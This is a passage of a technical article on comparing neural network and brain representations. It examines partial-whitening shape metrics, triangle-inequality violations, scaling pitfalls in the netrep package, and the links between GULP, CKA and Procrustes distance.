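The angular version ignores the overall size of A and B, so it is zero whenever A is a positive multiple of BQ. At α = 1, A and B are the centered activations, so the angle is zero exactly when the two networks have the same shape in Kendall's sense, or mirror-image shapes. With partial whitening, however, ignoring the size of A is not the same as ignoring the size of X.

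Two networks can have the same response patterns but different singular values, say 3 and 1 in the first and 7 and 3 in the second. The ratios of these values are 3 and 2.33, so no rotation and rescaling turns one network into the other, and their Procrustes angle is 0.083. At α = 0.5, the blend averages each singular value with 1, which gives 2 and 1 for the first network and 4 and 2 for the second. The second pair is twice the first, so the angle after blending is zero.

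In general, the blend gives an angle of zero to two networks with the same patterns if, for some positive k, their singular values satisfy

s = k s′ + (k − 1)(1 − α)/α

At α = 0.5 and k = 2 this becomes s = 2s′ + 1, which takes 3 to 7 and 1 to 3. Every network therefore belongs to a family of networks that have different shapes but zero angle between them. Because of the same shift, the blend is not invariant to scale, and the network with values 3 and 1 is 0.06 radians from a doubled copy of itself.

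Ridge has the same problem in a different place. Its formula can be written as

1/f(s)² = (1 − α) + α/s²

which is the blend applied to the reciprocals of the variances. At α = 0.5, a network with variances 1 and 1/3 is therefore at angular distance zero from one with variances 1/3 and 1/7. The power formula has no such problem, because multiplying every s^α by k is the same as multiplying every s by k^(1/α), which leaves the shape alone.

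Williams and colleagues' statement that the angle defines a metric for any α from 0 to 1 is correct for the whitened, normalized matrices. Symmetry and the triangle inequality also hold for the original shapes, but under the blend and ridge formulas two unequal shapes can have a distance of zero.

Scaling every activation matrix to the same norm before whitening solves the problem. Suppose the angle is still zero after scaling, so that f(s) = k f(s′) for each pair of corresponding singular values. If k were above 1, every f(s) would exceed its counterpart, and because f is increasing, so would every s. The first matrix would then have a larger norm than the second, which contradicts the scaling. The same argument rules out k below 1. So k = 1, the singular values agree, and the networks have the same shape. In the example, scaling to norm 1 changes 3 and 1 to 0.949 and 0.316, and 7 and 3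 to 0.919 and 0.394. The angle between the two networks at α = 0.5 is then 0.034 radians.

### What breaks the triangle inequality

The proof covers distances that end with an arccosine or a Euclidean norm. Many studies instead report 1 minus the mean canonical correlation, which is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) points out that the correlation of two variables is the cosine of the angle between them after centering. Suppose three networks X, Z and Y have one neuron each, and their centered responses lie in one plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The correlation of Z with each of the others is cos 30° = 0.866, and the correlation of X with Y is cos 60° = 0.5. The distances from X to Z and from Z to Y are then 0.134 each, which add up to 0.268, but the distance from X to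 Y is 0.5. If the distance is the angle itself, the two shorter distances add up to 60 degrees, which equals the distance from X to Y, so the triangle inequality holds.

The cause is the flat bottom of the cosine curve. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2, so halving an angle divides the distance by about four, and two half steps cost about half as much as one whole step. Writing r for the cosine of the aligned angle (the mean canonical correlation at α = 0), a detour through Z is shorter than the direct route exactly when

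r(X, Z) + r(Z, Y) > 1 + r(X, Y)

Since r is never negative, a violation requires at least one similarity above 0.5. Among very similar networks, a violation occurs roughly when the squared angles from Z to X and from Z to Y add up to less than the squared angle from X to Y. The triangle then has an obtuse corner at Z, so Z lies more or less between X and Y.

The same problem affects distances based on ordinary correlations. In *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, Solo (2019) notes that 1 − ρ is widely used to cluster gene expression data and brain images, and proves that neither 1 − ρ nor 1 − |ρ| satisfies the triangle inequality. The square roots √(1 − ρ) and √(1 − ρ²) do satisfy it. Solo's appendix gives a general rule that also applies to shape distances: a strictly increasing concave function that is zero at zero turns a metric into another metric. On the range of θ, √(1 − r) equals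 √2 sin(θ/2) and √(1 − r²) equals sin θ, and both are concave. A user who has saved only values of r can therefore get a metric by applying either square root formula or the arccosine.

Choosing α separately for each pair of networks also breaks the triangle inequality, even with the correct arccosine. The proof needs Z to have the same whitened form when it is compared with X and with Y. The inequality fails for three networks from the four-input example if each pair's distance is its smallest blend angle over all α. The original network and the one with exchanged sizes have distance 0, at α = 0. The original and the network that shares only its large pattern are 0.14 apart, at α = 1. But the exchanged network and the one that shares only the large pattern are at least 1.05 apart at every α, which is more than the total of 0.14 through the original.

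The researcher may, on the other hand, set one α for the whole collection, or even a different α for each network based on that network's own activations. Each network then has a single whitened form, and the triangle inequality holds. (With a different α for each network, the sets of equivalent networks change again.)

The netrep guide by Williams demonstrates scoring on inputs that were not used for the alignment. The first line of the proof fails in this less obvious case, because Q₂Q₁ cannot fit the training inputs better than the best direct alignment does, but it may well fit the held-out inputs better.

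An extreme case again needs only one neuron per network, so alignment can only keep or flip the sign of the responses. On the training inputs, let the responses of X, Z and Y lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Z correlates positively with both X and Y, so those alignments keep the sign, but X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, so their alignment flips it. Suppose all three networks respond identically to the held-out inputs. The held-out distances are then 0 from X to Z, 0 from Z to Y, and π from X to Y, which violates the triangle inequality. Real violations should be milder, but they have the same cause, because each pair's rotation is fitted separately to chance features of the training sample.

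If the held-out distances must form a metric, all networks can be aligned to one common reference instead. The package's frechet_mean function estimates an average network and can return the others aligned to it. Each network then has one transformation, whichever network it is compared with, so the held-out distances obey the triangle inequality. The fit is looser because the rotation is no longer optimized for each pair.

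### Zero-padding in netrep

The netrep code has one more dependence on the partner network, which affects only the Euclidean score. LinearMetric adds the padding before it whitens, which distorts the constant meant to preserve total variance. The whitening function computes this constant from the sum of the expected variances in all directions after whitening. The blend formula gives each padded direction an expected variance of about (1 − α)², but the padded columns stay at zero. The constant is therefore too small, by an amount that depends on the number of padded columns and so on the partner's width.

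The error is small when the singular values are large. For the network with singular values 10 and 1 at α = 0.5, two padded columns lower the constant from 1.80 to 1.78. At α = 0, the error no longer depends on the singular values, and a 100-neuron network keeps only a tenth of its variance when its partner has 1,000 neurons. According to a note in the code, padded comparisons need some regularization (α > 0). The code doesn't enforce this, and doing so would not remove the error, which occurs at every α below 1.

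Padding can change the distances enough to violate the triangle inequality. For example, at α = 0.5, two one-neuron networks with uncorrelated responses of norm 1 have a Euclidean distance of √2, or about 1.41. When the code compares either one with a nine-neuron network whose activity is close to zero, it pads the single neuron with eight columns. This reduces the neuron's total variance from 1 to about 1/3, so its distance to the nine-neuron network is about 0.58. The total distance through the nine-neuron network is therefore about 1.15, which is less than the direct distance of 1.41.

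Users of the Euclidean score can avoid the problem by padding all matrices to the width of the widest network before calling the package, or by reducing them all to the same number of principal directions.

### Violations in mouse brain regions and trained networks

Williams and colleagues checked how often 1 minus the similarity r violates the triangle inequality in real data. They used α = 1, which means no whitening, so r was the cosine of the Procrustes angle.

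The first collection came from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public set of recordings from the mouse brain. The mice watched a two-minute film clip, whose 1,600 frames served as inputs. The researchers pooled the neurons in each anatomical region across recording sessions, averaged the responses over ten showings of the clip, smoothed them over time and kept the top 100 principal directions. This left 48 regions and 1,128 pairs. For 17 of those pairs (1.5%), the direct distance was greater than the total distance through at least one third region, which violates the triangle inequality. A standard form of representational similarity analysis that uses rank correlations produced violations in 14 pairs.

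The second collection was a sample of 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a database of about 423,000 network designs. In their first layer, called the Stem, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs (about 10%) had violations. Williams and colleagues had expected more violations in large collections with many similar networks. The rule for r also suggests that larger collections will have more violations, because a pair needs only one suitable network in between. A pair from a collection of 2,000 has 1,998 candidates, compared with 46 for a pair of brain regions. Comparing the two percentages therefore gives little evidence about whether trained networks are more prone to violations than brain regions.

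The researchers also used Ward's method to build two hierarchical clusterings of the brain regions, one from 1 − r and one from the angle, and the trees were about 85% similar. The 17 pairs don't necessarily explain the whole difference. Both measures rank all pairs in the same order, but Ward's method also uses the sizes of the distances, so a nonlinear change of scale can change the tree even where the triangle inequality holds throughout. Methods that use only the order, such as single linkage and complete linkage, would have given trees with the same branches for both measures. The similarity score also doesn't show which tree describes the brain better.

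### What the triangle inequality buys

In clustering, the triangle inequality ensures that two networks close to a third are close to each other. Solo argues that without it, two members of a cluster could be arbitrarily far apart even though both are close to its center.

The triangle inequality guarantees that farthest-first traversal, a simple clustering algorithm, produces clusters whose largest radius is at most twice the best possible. The algorithm picks any item as the first center, then repeatedly adds the item farthest from its nearest existing center until it has k centers. Every other item joins its nearest center. Let R be the largest distance from any item to its center. The k centers and an item at distance R are k + 1 items that all lie at least R apart. Any division into k clusters must put two of these items in the same cluster, and if both are within a distance t of that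 cluster's center, the triangle inequality gives R ≤ 2t. *Performance guarantees for hierarchical clustering* (Dasgupta and Long, 2005) builds on this traversal to construct a full hierarchy whose largest radius is at most eight times the best possible at every number of clusters.

*Structural Tractability Frontiers for Metric Repair* (2026), which studies how to correct distances that violate the triangle inequality, states that guarantees of this kind "simply cease to hold" when the inequality fails. For 1 − r, the loss is limited because √(1 − r) is a metric. A direct distance can be at most twice as long as a detour, and the factor for farthest-first traversal rises from two to four.

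Dasgupta and Long show that even in a metric space, single linkage can exceed the best cluster radius by a factor of k, and average and complete linkage by a factor of log₂ k. Their guarantee applies only to their own algorithm, not to the Ward trees of the brain regions.

There is some experimental evidence that violations hurt Ward clustering. *A Family of Tractable Graph Distances* (2018) reports that when violations were artificially inserted into the distances used to cluster graphs, as little as 1% made the clusters significantly worse. That figure is only loosely comparable to the 1.5% of brain region pairs, because inserted violations need not stay within the factor-of-two limit that applies to 1 − r.

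Nearest-neighbor search depends on the inequality more directly. Suppose a user wants all networks within some radius of a query network X, and has already stored the distance between a reference network Y and each candidate Z. By the triangle inequality, d(X, Z) is at least d(X, Y) − d(Y, Z). If this bound exceeds the radius, the search can skip Z without computing its distance to X. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, lists about a dozen index structures that work this way and warns that they may return incomplete results if the distance violates the inequality.

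For the three one-neuron networks, 1 − r gives a distance of 0.5 from X to Y and 0.134 from Y to Z, so the triangle inequality would place Z at least 0.366 from X. The true distance from X to Z is 0.134, so a search within 0.2 of X that used this bound would wrongly skip Z. With angles, the bound is 60 − 30 = 30 degrees, which equals the true angle between X and Z.

Schubert also derives a bound that works on the similarities themselves:

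r(X, Z) ≤ r(X, Y) r(Y, Z) + √( (1 − r(X, Y)²)(1 − r(Y, Z)²) )

This is the triangle inequality for angles written in terms of cosines, so it also holds for aligned similarities. A search can apply it to saved values of r without converting them to angles. The bound is tighter than the corresponding one from Euclidean distances between normalized vectors.

Skipping comparisons matters when each one takes a lot of computing. The NAS-Bench-101 experiments took 260 core-years, including pilot runs and some unpublished experiments. But they compared every pair of the 2,000 networks, and an exhaustive comparison finds the right neighbors whether or not the triangle inequality holds.

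Williams and colleagues placed each network as a point in Euclidean space so that straight-line distances approximated the Procrustes angles, which makes standard regression methods available. Straight-line distances always obey the triangle inequality, so no such map can exactly reproduce distances that violate it. Satisfying the inequality doesn't guarantee an exact map either, but about 20 dimensions were enough for a good approximation. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the trained networks. Two dimensions, the usual choice for plots, distorted the distances badly.

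In the map of the mouse brain, related regions lay close together, and the main axis separated cortical from subcortical regions. The positions also predicted each region's rank in an anatomical hierarchy derived from its wiring. For the trained networks, the positions predicted accuracy on test images moderately well, even when they came from the Stem layer, which has the same design in all 2,000 networks. All of these maps used α = 1, and the researchers did not try the same predictions with 1 − r, so it is unclear how much the metric itself contributed.

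## Units, sample counts and near-zero directions

At α = 0.5, the blend formula can give a distance close to Procrustes distance or one much closer to CCA for the same two networks, depending on the number of inputs and the units of the activations. The ridge formula's distance also depends on these, but shifts in the opposite direction. Both formulas combine each singular value with a fixed number, but the singular values grow with the number of inputs and the scale of the activations. α therefore has no fixed meaning under either formula until the researcher normalizes the data.

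### The number of inputs

Suppose a network's responses have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along their two principal directions. Each singular value is the standard deviation along its direction times the square root of the number of inputs. With 1,600 inputs, the number of film frames in the mouse recordings, the singular values are 40 and 4. With 100 inputs, they are 10 and 1.

The table shows the ratio between the two directions after partial whitening at α = 0.5. Procrustes distance leaves the ratio at 10, and CCA reduces it to 1.

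| Scatter matrix | Blend | Power | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the number of inputs | 1.8 | 3.16 | 7.1 |
| Undivided, 100 inputs | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Undivided, 1,600 inputs | 8.2 | 3.16 | 1.03 |
| Undivided, 10,000 inputs | 9.2 | 3.16 | 1.005 |

The blend gives each direction the size αs + (1 − α), where s is the direction's size in the original activations. Since s grows with the number of inputs and the size in the whitened activations is always 1, adding inputs moves the blend toward Procrustes distance.

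Ridge uses the inverse square root of (1 − α)XᵀX + αI. The XᵀX term, which whitens the data, grows with the number of inputs, while the αI term, which limits the whitening, stays the same. More inputs therefore move ridge toward CCA.

If all singular values grow by a factor c, the blend behaves as if the odds α/(1 − α) were multiplied by c, and ridge as if they were divided by c². With 1,600 inputs, switching from the divided to the undivided scatter matrix gives c = √1,600 = 40. Setting α to 0.5 on the undivided matrix then has the same effect as setting it to 0.976 on the divided one for the blend, or 0.0006 for ridge.

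Lange and colleagues divide by the number of inputs, but Williams does not. With 1,600 inputs, α = 0.5 in Lange and colleagues' program therefore corresponds to α = 0.024 in netrep.

Convolutional layers make the problem worse if each image position is a separate row. A layer with 32 × 32 positions has 1,024 rows per image, while a layer that averages over all positions has one. For the same images and standard deviations, the singular values differ by a factor of 32, so the same α gives different amounts of whitening within a single network. The analysis of 2,000 image classifiers by Williams and colleagues avoided this because it used α = 1.

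Their experiment on sample size did not. They measured how the distance between two image classifiers changed with the number of inputs, and one curve used α = 0.5. With the published formula, that curve drifts toward Procrustes distance as inputs are added, even if the estimates are perfect. Some of the plotted change may therefore come from this drift rather than sampling error.

The supplement to the same paper treats a finite set of inputs as a sample from an unlimited population, such as all natural images. The inner product of two activation matrices, divided by the number of inputs m, then approximates a population average. The factor 1/m cancels out of the Procrustes angle, but not out of the blend or ridge formula. If the scatter matrix is not divided by m, then as m grows, the blend approaches Procrustes distance and ridge approaches CCA for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

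### Units and the loss of scale invariance

Changing the units has the same effect as changing the number of inputs. For the mouse recordings, Williams and colleagues counted spikes in bins of about 33 milliseconds (the supplement says 0.033355 ms, evidently meaning seconds). Converting these counts to spikes per second would multiply every activation by 30. At α = 0.5, the blend would then behave as it did at α = 0.97 in the old units, and ridge would behave as it did at α = 0.001.

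Lange and colleagues list the angular distance as invariant to scale because its formula divides by the norms of both matrices. This is correct at α = 0, the value they used, and at α = 1. At values in between, the distance depends on scale under the blend and ridge formulas, because partial whitening changes the proportions between directions by an amount that depends on scale, and dividing by the norms afterward doesn't undo this.

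Suppose a network has singular values 2 and 1, and a copy has all its activations multiplied by 10. At α = 0.5, the blend turns 2 and 1 into 1.5 and 1, and 20 and 10 into 10.5 and 5.5. The ratio of the larger value to the smaller is then 1.5 for the network and 1.91 for the copy, and the angle between the two is about 0.11 radians. Ridge also gives about 0.11, but the power formula gives zero.

The error can be larger than a real difference between networks. In the four-input example, the original network has singular values 10 and 1. Under the blend at α = 0.5, it is 0.32 radians from a copy of itself divided by 10, and 0.25 radians from the network that shares only its large pattern.

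The variance-preserving step in netrep does not help, because it multiplies all directions by one constant after their proportions have changed. The package's tests would not reveal the problem either, because they check that a random change of scale leaves the distance unchanged only at α = 1.

### Noise in near-zero directions

Real activation matrices often have directions with little or no variance, because some neurons never respond to the chosen inputs and others duplicate each other. If there are fewer inputs than neurons, some directions must have zero variance. Class labels are another example. Lange and colleagues compare layers to a matrix of one-hot labels with ten columns, one per class. Each row sums to 1, so every row sums to 0 after the columns are centered, and one direction has no variance.

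A direction that is exactly zero is harmless if the program avoids dividing by zero, because zero times any finite multiplier is still zero. A very small direction is a bigger problem for the blend, which gives every nonzero direction a size of at least 1 − α. At α = 0.5, even a tiny fluctuation ends up with a size of about 0.5. Ridge rescales a small direction of size s to about s/√α, which goes to zero with s.

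The effect adds up when there are many such directions. Suppose two networks each have 100 neurons and share ten signal patterns with a standard deviation of 1. Their other 90 directions contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, uncorrelated between the networks. The table uses α = 0.5 for the three formulas, with the scatter matrix divided by the number of inputs. The signal directions have size 1 in every row.

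| Whitening | Size of a noise direction | Noise share of total variance | Angle between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Procrustes) | 0.001 | 0.0009% | 0.004 |
| Ridge | 0.0014 | 0.002% | 0.006 |
| Power | 0.032 | 0.9% | 0.13 |
| Blend | 0.5 | 69% | 1.26 |
| Full (CCA) | 1 | 90% | 1.47 |

The blend makes two networks with the same signal look almost unrelated. Even at α = 0.9, 8% of the variance is still noise and the angle is 0.41. If the researcher has 1,600 inputs and does not divide by that number, the noise share at α = 0.5 falls to 0.6%, but only because the blend then hardly whitens.

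Williams and colleagues advise setting α above zero when the covariance matrix has no inverse. This works better for ridge than for the blend, because under the blend a value slightly above zero gives almost no protection against noise.

### The eigenvalue floor in netrep

netrep sets a floor of 10⁻⁷ on the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which affects directions with s below about 0.0003. The multiplier for these directions is fixed at α + 3,162(1 − α), so their size after whitening is proportional to s. At α = 0.5, a direction with s = 0.001 is above the floor and has size 0.5 after whitening, while one with s = 0.00001 has size 0.016.

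The floor therefore suppresses rounding errors but rarely noise. In the example with 90 noise directions, a standard deviation of 0.001 over 1,600 inputs gives s = 0.04, more than 100 times the cutoff.

The floor is also an absolute number, so its effect depends on the units. Magnetic recordings of the brain have values around 10⁻¹³ in tesla, so all their eigenvalues would fall below the floor, and netrep would multiply every direction by the same constant. A user who asked for CCA with α = 0 would get the Procrustes angle without any warning.

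Large activations can also make the multipliers of the smallest directions depend on rounding errors. Neural networks usually store activations in single precision, which has about seven significant digits. If the largest eigenvalue is 1,600, rounding errors in the eigenvalues can reach about 10⁻⁴, which is 1,000 times the floor. Converting the activations to double precision before calling netrep avoids this.

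### Ways of setting the scale

Dividing the scatter matrix by the number of inputs removes the dependence on sample count but not on units. This scaling suits data where the overall size of the activity is meaningful and all networks use the same units, such as several recordings in spikes per second.

Scaling every matrix to the same total norm removes both dependences. As shown earlier, it also ensures that only networks with the same shape have an angle of zero. The choice of norm still affects how strongly a given α whitens. A norm of 1 is common, but it makes the singular values small in wide layers. With 100 dimensions, a direction of average variance has s = 0.1. At α = 0.5, the blend reduces the ratio between that singular value and one a tenth as large from 10 to 1.09, which is almost full whitening.

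A norm of √p, where p is the number of dimensions, is easier to interpret:

X → X · √p / ‖X‖

The squared singular values then have an average of 1, and all three formulas leave a direction with s = 1 unchanged. In the 100-dimensional case, the blend now leaves a ratio of 1.82 instead of 1.09. For the network with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, the ratio at α = 0.5 is 2.1 under the blend and 5.9 under ridge, regardless of the number of inputs or the units. The floor in netrep is now always one ten-millionth of the average variance per direction.

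A third option is to scale each column to the same norm, so that every neuron has equal variance. This makes sense when the neurons have unrelated units. However, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes that it does not preserve the angles or distances between the responses to different inputs. The distance between networks also stops being invariant to rotations of the original data. In the four-input network, the two neurons are the principal directions, so equalizing their variances whitens the network fully. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons already have the same variance, so equalizing changes nothing. The network and its rotated copy are then 0.69 radians apart, even at α = 1.

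### Principal components or zero-padding

When networks differ in width, keeping only the top principal directions removes many near-zero directions, but this selects directions by variance even when the distance is meant to ignore variance. Lange and colleagues point out that a linear transformation can change which directions remain, so the distance at α = 0 is no longer invariant to such transformations. In the four-input example, the original network and the one with exchanged sizes have a CCA angle of 0. If the researcher keeps one principal direction of each, the first network retains one pattern and the second retains the other, and the angle rises to its maximum of 1.57.

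Keeping a fixed number of directions does not guarantee that all of them are large. Williams and colleagues kept 100 for each mouse brain region, after smoothing the responses over time with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 20 frames. This filter reduces a fluctuation with 50 cycles over the 1,600 frames to about 1/2,200 of its amplitude. There are only about 100 independent patterns this slow or slower (a sine and a cosine for each of 50 frequencies), so the last of the 100 directions are probably thousands of times smaller than the first. They hardly matter at α = 1, but the blend at a low α would enlarge them greatly.

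Zero-padding keeps all the distances between responses, as the netrep guide points out, and it does not affect the angle at α = 1. At α = 0, however, it sets a minimum distance between networks of different widths. Suppose one network has 100 neurons, another has 1,000, and both have full rank. After whitening, their norms are √100 and √1,000, and at most 100 canonical correlations can be nonzero. The cosine of the angle is therefore at most

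100 / (√100 · √1,000) = 0.316

and the angle is at least 1.25, even if the wide network contains an exact copy of the narrow one. Dividing the sum of correlations by the smaller width would give a distance of zero here, but it would break the triangle inequality. Two unrelated narrow networks could both be at distance zero from the same wide network.

Lange, Kwok and colleagues stopped using whitening in a later version of their work, *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (2023). They center each matrix, reduce or pad it to 100 dimensions, and scale it to norm 1. They rejected full whitening because they wanted the distance to reflect variance. They rejected partial whitening because it "distorts the pre-shape space", the space of centered and scaled matrices in which they compute shortest paths between layers. They say that reducing to 100 dimensions lowers the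 bias from a limited number of inputs but introduces a moderate bias in distances to the class labels.

### A recommended order of steps

Their first three steps also work as preparation for partial whitening, with a norm of √p instead of 1.

1. Convert the activations to double precision and center each column. Otherwise a constant offset would count as a direction with large variance, and rounding errors could determine the multipliers of the smallest directions.
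2. Choose one number of dimensions p for the whole collection, and reduce or pad every matrix to it. With a single p, each network keeps the same prepared form in every comparison, as the triangle inequality requires. Reduction is usually the better choice under the blend, because it removes many of the directions that the formula would enlarge. If invariance to linear transformations at α = 0 matters more, padding is safer.
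3. Scale each matrix to norm √p. This has to come after the reduction, which changes the norm, and before whitening, which changes the proportions between directions. If the overall size of the activity matters, divide every matrix by the square root of the number of inputs instead and use the Euclidean distance.
4. Look at the smallest singular values before applying the blend. If they are probably noise, set those directions to zero or use ridge. The power formula needs no scaling for the angle, but it also enlarges small directions.
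5. Apply partial whitening, align the matrices and compute the angle. The angle formula divides by the norms again, which is necessary because whitening has changed them.

The netrep package accepts matrices prepared in this way without any change to its code. When scoring held-out inputs, the user should apply the column means, principal directions and scaling factor from the training inputs. A new scaling factor would put the held-out activations in different units from the means that netrep stores and subtracts.

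## Choosing α by what a linear decoder could read

Fixing the scale of the activations makes each α correspond to a definite amount of whitening, but gives no reason to prefer one amount over another. The main principled argument for choosing an amount is based on decoders, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, such as whether an image contains a dog. A decoder can read a signal from a direction with almost no variance only if its weights can be very large. Researchers can therefore choose the amount of whitening to match the decoders they care about, using full whitening for decoders whose weights can be any size and less whitening for more restricted ones.

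### How a ridge penalty treats small directions

A linear decoder predicts a target z, which has one number per input, by a weighted sum Xw of the activations. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimize

(1/m)‖z − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the price of large weights. Let v = s²/m be the variance along a principal direction. The decoder splits the target into parts that follow the response patterns in U, and keeps a fraction

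v / (v + λ)

of each part. In matrix form its prediction is Kz, where K has the response patterns as eigenvectors and these fractions as eigenvalues. The decoder keeps half of the target along a direction with v = λ, nearly everything along much larger directions and almost nothing along much smaller ones.

In the four-input network, the singular values 10 and 1 give variances of 25 and 0.25. With λ = 0.25, the decoder recovers 99% of a target that follows the large pattern and 50% of one that follows the small pattern. As λ approaches zero, recovery of both targets approaches 100%. With λ = 2,500, the decoder recovers 1% of the first target and 0.01% of the second, in proportion to the patterns' variances.

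The ridge formula adds a constant k to each s². When k = mλ, the squared singular values it produces are proportional to these fractions, so choosing α in the ridge formula is the same as choosing a ridge penalty.

### GULP

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) built a distance on this idea in *GULP* ("GULP is Uniform Linear Probing"). They center each network's activations and scale them to a total variance of 1. For a given target, they fit a ridge decoder to each of two networks and take the root-mean-square difference between the decoders' predictions over inputs. The distance between the networks is the largest such difference over all targets with a mean square of at most 1.

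To compute it, they give a formula in terms of covariance matrices. For a finite set of inputs it amounts to

d² = ‖K_X − K_Y‖²

where K_X and K_Y are the prediction matrices of the two networks. Writing a and b for the fractions v/(v + λ) in the two networks, and u and u′ for their response patterns, this is

d² = Σ aᵢ² + Σ bⱼ² − 2 Σ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ · u′ⱼ)²

The last sum, without the factor 2, is the ridge CCA similarity in its squared form. The researchers describe GULP as the distance and ridge CCA as the inner product in the same geometry.

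Since d is a Euclidean distance between two matrices, it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, with no alignment step. For λ > 0, d is zero exactly when a rotation or reflection maps one normalized network to the other, while at λ = 0 any invertible linear transformation between them is enough. With the ridge formula, the angular shape metric can be zero for unequal shapes. GULP avoids this because it does not divide by a norm after whitening.

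However, the formula does not compute the largest disagreement. For a given target z, the predictions differ by (K_X − K_Y)z, so the largest disagreement is the largest singular value of K_X − K_Y. The formula instead gives the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The proof in the appendix is wrong because it maximizes over targets separately for each input before averaging, while the definition requires one target for all inputs.

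The worst-case and typical disagreements can differ greatly. Suppose λ = 0 and two networks each have 100 directions, with no response pattern in common. In the worst case, one decoder reproduces the target perfectly and the other misses it entirely, so the disagreement is 1. The formula gives √200, or 14.1. For a target with random values on 10,000 inputs, the typical disagreement is 14.1/√10,000, or 0.14.

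The error is always an overestimate, so a small GULP distance still guarantees that no target of this size produces a large disagreement, but a large distance can consist of many small disagreements.

### CKA as an average over decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret the same formula as an average, and bring other measures into the same scheme. Their decoder maximizes

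(1/m) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The matrix G sets the penalty. With G = aC + bI, where C is the covariance matrix, the penalty is a times the mean squared output of the decoder plus b times the squared size of its weights. If the decoder is a neuron that reads the activity of others, the first term represents the energy it uses to fire, and the second represents the resources it needs to build and maintain strong synapses.

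The similarity of two networks for one target is the inner product of the two sets of predictions. Over all targets, the best and worst cases are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X). Averaging instead over targets whose values on different inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance gives the trace of K_XK_Y, and dividing by ‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖ turns this into a cosine.

With a = 1 and b = 0, this cosine is the mean squared canonical correlation for networks of equal width. With a = 1 and b = λ, the average squared difference between the predictions is the squared GULP distance. With a = 0, the penalty applies only to the weights, and the cosine is centered kernel alignment (CKA).

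CKA is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in place of CCA. It starts from the m × m matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries are inner products between a network's responses to pairs of inputs, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. In its linear form, with σ₁, …, σₙ again the singular values of XᵀY,

CKA = (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as CCA with added eigenvalue terms, which weight each squared overlap between two response patterns by the variance of both.

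√(1 − CKA) is a metric, up to the usual equivalences, because CKA is the cosine of an angle between two fixed matrices and √(1 − cos θ) obeys the triangle inequality. This contradicts Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who write that 1 − CKA, as a squared distance, does not yield a metric.

In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues take Vinod's canonical ridge, sum the squared singular values and normalize the sum so that it does not shrink as the penalty grows. The resulting score is the mean squared canonical correlation when the penalty is zero and approaches linear CKA as the penalty goes to infinity. With a different normalization and an infinite penalty on only one network, the score becomes the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

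They then set the method aside because selecting the penalty by cross-validation would take a lot of computing, and the result would depend on the sample size. They also thought that regularization made the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that the decoder gives the penalty a clear meaning, and that being able to vary it is an advantage. This answers the objection about meaning, but the value of the penalty still has to be chosen.

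### Why the unwhitened end is CKA

All of these measures use the same ridge whitening as the ridge shape metric, but they compare the whitened matrices A and B differently. The shape metric adds up the singular values of AᵀB, while GULP, ridge CCA and CKA add up their squares. So the two families end in different places:

| Singular values of AᵀB | Full whitening | No whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Added up | Mean canonical correlation | Procrustes similarity |
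| Squared, then added up | Mean squared canonical correlation | CKA |

CKA squares the singular values, so it depends on the large directions even more than Procrustes distance does. A pattern with singular value s in both networks adds s² to the Procrustes similarity and s⁴ to the numerator of CKA. For the four-input network and the one with exchanged sizes, the cosine of the Procrustes angle is 20/101, or 0.20, and CKA is 200/10,001, or 0.02.

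Boix-Adserà and colleagues were surprised to find that, across pairs of image classifiers, GULP at intermediate λ had a nearly linear relationship with Procrustes distance. The way these measures weight shared patterns may explain this. Squared GULP distance weights them equally at one end of the range of λ and by s⁴ at the other, so squared Procrustes distance, which weights them by s², should lie somewhere between.

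An argument for a particular λ based on decoders therefore directly supports using GULP or a ridge version of CKA. It supports using the shape metric at the matching α only to the extent that this metric constrains what decoders can do.

### How Procrustes distance limits decoding distance

Harvey and colleagues prove that it does. They build on an identity from the 2023 paper by Harvey and colleagues: Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, a quantity from quantum information theory, between the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Let P be the Euclidean Procrustes distance between the partly whitened activations, and D the average decoding distance ‖K_X − K_Y‖ under the same penalty. If both prediction matrices have trace 1, then

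P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

R, the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, measures how many directions the difference between the networks is spread over. It is the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, R is r. If K_X and K_Y both have trace 1, R is at least 2.

If P is small, D must be small too, whatever R is. But when R is large, D can be small even if P is not. For example, suppose two networks share one response pattern that accounts for half of each network's variance. The other half is unrelated between the networks and either lies in one direction or is spread equally over 100 directions. The table shows both cases without whitening.

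| Unrelated half lies in | Cosine of Procrustes angle | CKA | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 100 directions | 0.5 | 0.99 | 200 | 0.07 |

CKA and the decoding distance are almost unaffected by the unrelated half of the variance once it is spread over 100 directions, because each direction has only 0.5% of the variance and squaring makes that negligible. Procrustes distance adds up the small differences, so its angle is 60 degrees in both rows.

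*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA close to 1 implies a small Procrustes error. This is compatible with the previous result because how close CKA must be to 1 depends on the number of directions. With 1,000 unrelated directions instead of 100, CKA would be 0.999 and the Procrustes angle would still be 60 degrees.

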